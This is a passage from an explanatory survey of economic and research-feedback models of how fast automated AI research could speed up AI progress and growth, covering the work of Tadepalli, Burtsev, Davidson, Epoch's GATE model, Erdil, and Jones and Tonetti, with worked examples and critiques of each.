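The third step is the weakest. The 60% comes from the distribution of METR's task lengths, and METR chose those tasks to test AI, not to represent the working hours of AI researchers. Tadepalli fitted the distribution to only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of them above 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the 60% to about 30%. The calculation also assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, although AI fails half the time on tasks of that length.

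The capability condition is nonetheless fairly robust. The return would still be about 1.4 at 30% per doubling, or about 1.3 if tasks could not replace one another at all, but it would fall to about 0.5 under both pessimistic assumptions together.

To allow for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges that span the published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
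|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is a share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose, and different choices would change it. Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. The data are also noisy and come from a period when compute and staff were both growing, but the conditions concern a future in which neither grows. The estimates also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the prices of running models cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates draw on about a decade of progress.

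The simulation is more informative about which input matters most to measure, which is the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

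Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow AI could therefore focus on efficiency. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. But a government would first have to know the return to within a few percent, and current estimates of efficiency growth are far too imprecise for that.

The model also leaves out two factors that matter in other forecasts. It includes compute for running automated researchers but not for experiments. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at a task it could already do, so it has no equivalent of the AI Futures Model's fastest takeoffs, which depend on research taste.

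### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the same threshold through a quantity like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. In Burtsev's model, a small improvement in AI grows from one development cycle to the next if the reproduction number, R, is above one:

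R = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / rise in difficulty

Suppose AI that is 1% better at research could make later research 0.8% more productive, but only half of this benefit survives testing, training and release. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.5% harder, R is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, and the effect dies away. If the company removes some bottlenecks and three quarters of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold, even though the company's AI is no more capable than before.

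In the simplest case, AI supplies all the labour and every gain survives. The gain in productivity is then λ and the rise in difficulty is β, so R = λ/β, which is the same as r. Burtsev adds the possibility that part of the gain is lost, and a delay before the rest improves research.

More chips or staff make progress faster but don't change R in the basic model. A company could therefore be advancing very fast with R below one, or be above the threshold before anyone notices the acceleration. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how much each generation of AI contributes to the next and how much harder progress has become, because a benchmark curve that bends upwards isn't enough. The delay limits the speed of an explosion, since a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle.

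R can fall again as progress gets harder. In Burtsev's reference scenario, ability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Difficulty is 2 / (1 − ability), so it doubles by human-level AI and reaches five times its starting value at superintelligence. If the gain that survives were a constant 6, R would be 3 today, 1.5 at human level and 0.6 at superintelligence. Self-amplification would end before superintelligence arrived, though slower progress could continue and a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit.

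Burtsev describes such scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and the positions of human-level AI and superintelligence are arbitrary. The other models in this group don't provide a timetable either. In Eth and Davidson's model, the explosion starts whenever AI can do all AI research. Tadepalli's conditions describe long-run behavior, so a draw counts as an explosion even if the acceleration begins decades from now. Forecasters can use these models to test whether the acceleration in *AI 2027* is plausible, but to get a date they must add a separate estimate of when AI will automate research.

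Burtsev extends the model to several research groups that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each passes on benefits worth 0.4 to the other. Neither would sustain an explosion alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which is above the threshold. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss an explosion already under way across the industry.

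## Models that include the wider economy

AI can speed up its own development by doing research, and it can also earn money that pays for more chips, experiments and staff. Models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this revenue because they hold chips and staff fixed. Including revenue relaxes that limit, but a model must then also account for chip factories, investors and the many businesses that have to adopt AI before it earns much.

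### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, on how long AI would take to go from having a large economic effect to being able to do all cognitive work. In the report, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year, and that enough chips exist to run every copy they need. Workers received about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year.

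Davidson calculates the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20% of the tasks and training AI that can do all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. He bases this estimate on indirect evidence, such as how AI's abilities change with model size and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

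The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because these three factors multiply, their growth rates add. With human investment alone, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth would slow to 0.4 once the largest run's share of the world's AI chips could hardly rise further. An average of about 0.5 a year gives a takeoff of eight years.

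He then simulated the process in more detail. In the simulation, AI that can do more tasks speeds up software and hardware research and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

| Calculation | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full simulation, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full simulation with help from AI | 5 years |
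| Median when all the parameters vary | 3 years |

AI's help cuts the takeoff from twelve years to five. The takeoff shortens further, to three years, for two reasons. First, the gap can't be large if full automation needs only a little more compute than companies already use, and ruling out combinations of a large gap and a low compute requirement lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Second, AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

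The simulation gives a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of one longer than 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he also allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in training and deploying AI. He guessed that superintelligence would follow less than a year after full automation, which would multiply research effort on software more than tenfold.

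In Davidson's model, as in the AI Futures Model, an early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, but for a different reason. If full automation is easy, AI training will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. A company could then close much of the gap to full automation by buying a larger share, without waiting for better chips or algorithms.

Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed, gave 2053. Davidson used the same distribution for the compute requirement, so the ten-year difference came from larger spending, AI's help with research, and the option of running AI on far more chips to make up for weaker training.

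### The rerun with faster growth

Another forecaster reran the model in early 2025 and changed two inputs. In the original, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements showed physical training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, which together increase effective compute about twelvefold a year.

The forecaster's other change was to lower the compute required for full automation from the original median of 10^36 effective operations to about 2 × 10^32. The new figure came from applying Davidson's gaps to the forecaster's estimate that the best AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

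| Inputs | Full automation in the central scenario |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The forecaster also expected a lack of money to slow growth in compute. The average forecast date was 2030, with 2035 in the conservative scenario and 2026 in the aggressive one.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer as the model. Training runs at the end of 2024 used about 10^27 effective operations, so 2 × 10^32 is 200,000 times as many. Reaching that level takes 13 years if effective operations grow 2.5-fold a year, and five years, until late 2029, if they grow twelvefold. The feedback loops bring the date forward by about a year. They have a larger effect when the inputs grow slowly, because AI's help has more time to build up.

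The rerun's support for a date around 2030 depends on how accurate its two new inputs are. The growth rates came from measurements, but the 2.5% was a judgment based on METR's machine-learning benchmark and interviews with researchers rather than a count of tasks. The rerun barely changed the length of takeoff, measured from the first substantial automation, which went from four years to two or three.

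### How GATE works

In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), initiated by Ege Erdil, then a researcher there. GATE is an integrated assessment model. Such models are best known from climate economics, where they link a physical process to the economy that drives it and is harmed by it. Davidson had projected how fast people would raise their spending on AI, whereas the technical paper *GATE* (2025) calculates that spending within the model.

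The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute. The money can go to chips, research on better chips, or research on better software. Both kinds of research follow Jones's equation, except that the input is money instead of labour and progress slows to zero as efficiency nears a physical limit. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. When the stock of chips is expanding very rapidly, doubling the pace more than quadruples the cost. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

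The automation module turns effective compute into a share of tasks, f:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI. The share of tasks automated stays at its present level, f₀, until C reaches C₀. At C₁, AI can do every task in the economy. The distance between C₀ and C₁ is a version of Davidson's gap. Every tenfold increase in compute between them automates the same additional share, so the last tasks are no harder to automate than the others. In Kwa's S-shaped curve, the last few percent take more and more compute.

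The production module uses the remaining compute to run "digital workers", which join humans on the tasks that AI can do. Humans can also move to other tasks. The tasks are weak substitutes, with a default elasticity of about 0.61. Total labour, buildings and machines together produce output, which the economy consumes or reinvests.

A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, decides how much to reinvest. The planner wants to maximize the long-run welfare of an average household and, by default, knows exactly how much automation each unit of compute will bring. Epoch AI chose this set-up to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. It is a common starting point in economics, but the resulting investment path is the one that would be worth following if everyone knew that full automation was coming.

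### GATE's growth figures

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reports that economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, within two decades the model's economy has enough compute to automate most tasks.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how little automation fast growth requires. With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to do 50–70% of tasks.

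This follows from the production formula. If digital workers are so plentiful that AI's tasks never hold up the rest, total labour depends only on how many tasks are left to people and whether displaced workers can move to them.

| Tasks AI does | Labour multiplied by, if workers can move | Labour multiplied by, if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
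| 90% | 345 | 34 |

If the economy went from 0% to 30% automated in five years, and buildings and machines kept pace, output would grow by about 20% a year. If the same automation took twenty years, output would grow by less than 5% a year. GATE's high growth rates therefore come mainly from the speed of automation, which results from the planner's investment.

Potlogea and Ho report that the planner would spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting full automation even slightly sooner is worth a great deal to a planner who is certain it will work.

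In the default simulation, the world economy is growing by 23% a year by 2027, nearly eight times the recent average. Potlogea and Ho call this "extremely unlikely". That growth depends on the world investing a quarter of its output in AI in 2025, the model's first year, which did not happen.

Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme:

- Researchers capture only part of the value of their discoveries, so they invest less.
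- Investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

With all of these switched on, growth is still 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation. Adding the first two cuts first-year investment from 24% of world output to 15%, almost entirely because of the investors' uncertainty. Epoch AI points out that the setting for uncaptured value is harsher than necessary, because it also makes the research itself less productive.

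Potlogea and Ho can't say which of several explanations accounts for the remaining gap between modelled and actual investment. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. It seems at least as plausible that the model is wrong. Its first year is so far from the facts that there is little reason to trust its dates, though it could still be right that partial automation has large effects when it happens quickly.

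They conclude that near-certainty either for or against explosive growth is unjustified. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. GATE's results can't refute such a forecast, because the model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, which people who expect slow growth often doubt.

### Criticism from both directions

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's separation of hardware and software improvements and its serious treatment of bottlenecks. His main criticism was that the model keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks fixed. AI that now handles routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI would change during the period the model covers. New tasks may also appear as old ones disappear, but GATE's list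 of tasks never changes.

Golub also questioned whether society underinvests in AI research. Discoveries benefit people who didn't fund them, but AI can also harm people other than its developers, for example by making weapons harder to control. A planner who took those harms into account might want slower development.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI's earnings pay for chip factories. But he said its "fatal assumptions" amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. When he ran its 95th-percentile scenario, the result was much slower than his own median. He also noted that the model doesn't set aside compute for research experiments, although he thought companies spent more on those than on training or serving their models.

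Greenblatt's objection follows from GATE's equations. A digital worker in GATE does what a human worker does, and productivity outside AI never improves. AI contributes to research only by raising economic output, which increases the money available for research. Potlogea and Ho calculate that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by about 1,000% a year. The software intelligence explosion that others consider about as likely as not is therefore practically impossible in GATE, whatever the returns to software research.

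Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. Training compute has value in the model mainly because it automates more tasks, so training stops once no tasks are left to automate. Real companies might well keep training AI for work that no person can do. Epoch AI also says that GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not the organization's own forecasts, and that its qualitative results are more reliable than its numbers.

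This makes GATE a poor test of *AI 2027*, because the scenario's most important events take place after AI surpasses human researchers, the period GATE is least informative about.

### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil's own forecast is very different from GATE's default. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes less than ten. He wrote the essay a few weeks after *AI 2027* appeared and presented it as an argument against treating such short timelines as the default.

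He starts from revenue, since it measures what AI is worth in practice. Remote work pays about $7.4 trillion a year in wages in the US and, by his rough estimate, $20 trillion worldwide. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. If full automation means this figure reaches $20 trillion, it has to grow 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings. At the recent pace of about one doubling a year, that takes seven or eight years.

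Erdil expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash. When he wrote, Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already declining. He thought the growth rate would most plausibly drop by about 30% with each doubling. The table shows the effect of different rates of decline if the first doubling takes a year.

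| Drop in growth rate with each doubling | Time to grow 200-fold |
|---|---|
| None | 8 years |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 20% | 18 years |
| 30% | 33 years |
| 50% (a constant yearly increase) | About 200 years |

A 10% drop adds only about three years in the table, so the table doesn't support Erdil's claim that the exact figure doesn't matter because any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines. His conclusion requires a substantial slowdown. The $20 trillion target is also debatable. If competition made AI much cheaper than the workers it replaced, AI could do all remote work while chip sales were still far below those workers' wages. A target of $5 trillion would be two doublings closer.

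The forecast also depends on AI research not speeding up before the rest of the economy. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because both involve many messy details. He also expects shortages of experimental compute and real-world data to prevent a software intelligence explosion. He gives about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute at most doubles. He says these arguments are not very strong, and that if they failed he would consider an explosion about as likely as not.

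Erdil expects AI workers at first to need at least as much computation as the brains of the workers they replace. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimates that they are less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. At a common estimate of 10^15 operations per second for one brain, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 matched the brains of about four million people. In 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the capacity of all human brains.

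As evidence that AI was not yet more productive than people, he cited the industry's revenue of only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, which is close to world output per person. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had become much better. Revenue per chip is a useful check on claims about digital workers, but it measures what customers pay, and competition can keep prices low even as customers benefit more.

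One critic replied that Erdil's view leaves out AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. The critic argued that technology would surely advance more slowly if the smartest human were no smarter than today's average and everyone thought 50 times more slowly. By the same reasoning, such AI could speed up many fields without the economy having to grow first. Greenblatt's objection to GATE is essentially the same.

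Erdil expects explosive growth eventually, driven by chip production, ordinary investment and better technology across the whole economy. He thinks it will start only after AI has automated much of that economy, so it can't bring automation forward by much. GATE includes the same economic feedback, but its planner starts investing on a vast scale long before AI generates any revenue, whereas in Erdil's forecast investment follows revenue.

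His timelines have also shortened. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, his median was 40 years until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. By April 2025, his median for a similar milestone was 20 years. He expected US growth to exceed 5% a year even later, around 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

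### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) combines these loops in a more general way. It treats the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one can raise the productivity of research in others. For instance, better software makes it possible to run more automated researchers, and some of them can design better chips, which make it possible to run even more. An economic loop strengthens this feedback, because higher output pays for more research.

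In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth across the whole network becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. For a single sector in which AI does all the research, the condition is that r exceeds one.

A simplified version with two sectors that both follow Jones's equation shows how the condition works. Suppose AI does all software research, with an r of 0.8, so software progress alone would fizzle out. In chip research, AI does only 5% of the work, so 1% more automated researchers add 0.05% to the research input. But chip research has had high returns. If β is 0.2, as Jones estimated for chip density, and λ is 1, then r is 5.

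With a fixed budget, the number of automated researchers rises by 1% when either software or chips become 1% more efficient. Each cell of the table shows how much further improvement this extra research can sustain without progress slowing.

| Further improvement in | After 1% better software | After 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8% | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8% |
| Chips | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

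A 1% improvement in either sector leads to further improvements that total 1.05%, and those lead to another 1.1%. Each round is larger than the last, so progress accelerates. Progress in either sector alone would not accelerate, since 0.8 and 0.25 are both below one.

The four numbers form a matrix, and 1.05 is its largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix of inputs while leaving their proportions unchanged. Here that mix is 0.8 parts software improvement to 0.25 parts chip improvement, and each round of research makes it 1.05 times as large. With more sectors the matrix has more rows and columns, but progress still accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above one. Burtsev's combined R of 1.1 for two companies that learn from each other is also an eigenvalue.

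The economic loop adds to the total. If r for software were 0.7, the two sectors would add up to 0.95 and progress would slow. But if 1% more automated researchers also raised output enough for companies to buy 0.1% more chips, the total would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate.

So asking whether r for software is above or below one may be too narrow. Most of the estimates in the previous section were close to one, and a small contribution from elsewhere would be enough to push r above it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which drew on earlier work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, puts the chance of sustained acceleration from each loop by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

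The feedback loops with better odds are also slower. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to *GATE*, while a better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. A singularity here means infinite output at a finite date, as in the accelerating case of Jones's equation, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast within six years.

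Automating 5% of chip research matters so much in the two-sector example because adding more automated researchers can keep raising the research input without limit. That holds if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If it is 0.5, automating 5% of chip research can never raise the research input by more than about 11%, however many automated researchers there are, because people still have to do the other 95%. The loop through chips would then soon stop adding anything.

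Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition sets the same requirement for software research. Much of the disagreement with economists who expect slow growth is about how fast automation advances. The six-year figure is therefore of little use for predicting what happens if automation outside software stays at 5%, unless tasks are easier to substitute for one another than most of these models assume.

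### Where the dates come from

The three models explain different things, which is easy to miss because all of them produce curves that bend sharply upwards.

| Model | Takes as given | Calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | The compute needed for 20% and 100% of tasks, and how fast people raise spending | The date of full automation and the length of takeoff |
| GATE | The compute needed for automation, and a planner who invests for the long run | Investment, automation and economic growth |
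| Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model | The share of research that AI does in each sector | Whether growth becomes explosive, and how soon after automation |

Only Davidson's first model and GATE produce a date for automation, and in both the date depends on a guess about how much compute full automation needs. In the rerun, lowering that requirement alone moved the date by eight years. The 2026 model doesn't need this guess because it starts after automation has happened, so it can't be used to predict when the six years begin.

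None of the three offers a full alternative to *AI 2027*. Davidson's first model came out two years before the scenario and describes similar events happening later. Erdil's essay sets out a rival account, in which AI spreads through the economy before research takes off, but he supports it with separate calculations. GATE contains the economic side of that account, but its default settings produce growth that he doesn't expect for decades.

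The wider economy has little effect on the speed of takeoff in *AI 2027*, because AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year, too short a time for new chip factories to contribute much. The economy would matter more if software research alone couldn't sustain acceleration. Slower feedback loops through chip production and the wider economy could still do so over several years, and everyone who sells chips, electricity and land would see it happening.

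## The weak-links view of slow acceleration

The best-known advocate of the weak-links view is Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for the production of ideas underlies most of the models described so far. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that machines may eventually do every task a person can do, and that economic growth could well speed up as a result. He expects the speed-up to take decades, even if AI keeps improving, because of weak links, the tasks that still need people and hold back everything else.

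Jones starts from US income per person, which has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and some automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run growth rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that it may have taken all these inventions just to keep growth at 2%. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

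### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti turn this argument into a model. Output, Y, combines many tasks:

Y = (sum of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the amount of task i done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is set to 0.3. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines can therefore fully replace people within a task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Because σ is below one, total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

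To see what this implies, suppose machines start doing some tasks in unlimited quantities while the rest of the economy stays as it is. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, 33% of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
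| 95% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software makes the economy about 2% richer, which is software's share of GDP. At 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. In the published version of his essay, Jones also reports a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, even though he counts that labour as half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives this result if the elasticity is 0.2.

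There is reasonable evidence for a low elasticity. Recent studies mostly estimate the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers at 0.3 to 0.7, and the model implies an even lower elasticity between tasks. Computers' share of US income also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because their price dropped faster than their use grew. But these figures describe the whole economy. For AI research, Thomas Kwa's July estimate was at least 0.5, and the table shows how much a higher value matters.

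The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and was as productive there as the people already doing them, the one-time gain in output would be about 78% instead of 19%, at an elasticity of 0.3.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to explain past growth. They look at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and more machines can't account for. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The model splits this into two parts:

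productivity growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people)

The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation, is at most −0.1% a year. Machines earned about 35% of income and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which contributes 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points. Nearly all the growth therefore came from replacing people, who improve slowly, with machines that improve quickly.

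Productivity growth also depended on machines continuing to take over new tasks. If machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of that growth would not have happened. Those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further hardly mattered, and the tasks still done by people would have limited growth.

The weakest part of this accounting is the count of tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. In their January draft, they called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

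### An explosion that takes decades

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, which raises output and so increases research funding.

The weak-links model is run with two sets of numbers. In the slow case, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

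| | AI continues the past | Every sector is like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth rate | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite by about 2060 |

These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper and differ from those in the January draft, where output in 2060 was 19% above trend. Jones's May slides give a faster path for the computer case, with growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Growth in the fast case starts at more than 4% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the case is better read as an extreme than as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti expect the outcome to fall between the two cases.

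In the fast case, income becomes infinite only if eventually no task needs a person. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. In the slow case, whether those tasks remain makes no visible difference for 75 years, so today's growth figures can't show which long-run path the economy is on.

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

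(people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the slow case, a rate of 1.7% gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or 0.98. In the fast case, a rate of 4% gives 2.1. As with r for software research, growth explodes if the result is above one. A rate of 1.75% would reach that threshold, and the rate estimated from ChatGPT's answers is 1.7%, so we can't tell from the data whether an explosion eventually happens. The claim that an explosion would be slow is better supported, because even a value of 2.1 takes about 40 years to produce one.

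### Picking the low apples

A related idea applies to AI research itself. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, given time. AI picks much faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of improvements still to be found is

h × e^(−aP − bM) + (1 − h) × e^(−aP)

where h is the share that AI can reach, P and M are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and a and b are the rates at which each finds improvements.

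Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and AI can find 60 of them. With equal budgets, people find 10% of all the remaining improvements each month, while AI finds half of the remaining ones that it is able to find.

| Months of work | Found by people alone | Found by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 |
| 6 | 47 | 59 |
| 9 | 61 | 60 |
| 12 | 72 | 60 |

AI is far ahead at first, but people overtake it in the ninth month.

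Suppose AI starts after people have worked for a year, with 28 improvements left to find. In three months it finds about 15 of them, which would have taken people seven months. In the next three months the same AI finds fewer than two, which would have taken people about six weeks. A company should therefore run each new AI until its returns fall to those of human researchers, then go back to paying the researchers, who continue at their old pace from a better starting point. Progress jumps with each generation of AI instead of speeding up permanently. In practice the jumps may blur into a smooth curve, because new models arrive often and each human discovery can open up more work for AI.

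Cunningham and Shetty find this pattern in the evidence from early 2026. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy had missed all of them but did not consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, AI-assisted entries gained around 1% each by tidying up calculations, while Muon, a new training method that people invented, gained 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on a well-studied problem is worth between a week and a month of professional effort.

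AI can do more now than it could then, so those figures are out of date. The distinction between shallow and deep improvements has held up better. In the TasteVal benchmark, AI beat the human baseline, apparently without inventing any new components.

The apple-picking model does allow an explosion, if each generation of AI gives the next a larger gain than it got itself. Suppose a ten-point gain in reach uncovers improvements that raise the next generation's reach by eight points. Later gains then shrink to 6.4 points, 5.1 and so on, and all the gains together add up to 50. If the first ten points led to twelve, the gains would keep growing for as long as improvements stayed that plentiful. The outcome depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain to be found, and there may be more of them in some areas than others. Prompts and the software around a model take little time or compute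 to test, so AI should do well there, whereas ideas for the main training run take much more of both.

Most of the other models can't show this pattern because they represent the state of research as a single number, such as algorithmic efficiency, that doesn't distinguish shallow improvements from deep ones. The apple-picking model leaves out the help AI gives to human researchers and any shortage of compute for experiments. Its slowdown happens because AI runs out of things it can find, whereas the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model slows because the unautomated tasks limit the value of all the others.

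### How fast the weak links disappear

The most direct objection is that Jones and Tonetti's automation rates are much too low. At 1.7% a year, machines would take about 41 years to take over half of the tasks that people do now. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, they would take 17 years. Tadepalli estimates that in AI research, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining human work roughly every four months. That estimate measures what AI is able to do, not what it has taken over, but the gap between the figures is still very large.

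Bayesian Investor, a blogger who attended a talk by Jones, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030, after which the scarce input will be something like energy instead of labour.

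The disagreement is more about the numbers in the model than about weak links. If automation is fast enough, the model produces an explosion, and Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent one in that case.

The economists reply that automating a whole job takes far longer than automating its most impressive part. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency's 2005 race for them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Both examples involve systems built for one purpose, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can learn the rest of the job too. The forecast of capable robots by 2030 also has little support beyond the hope that physical skills will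 improve as fast as mental ones have.

### Going around a weak link

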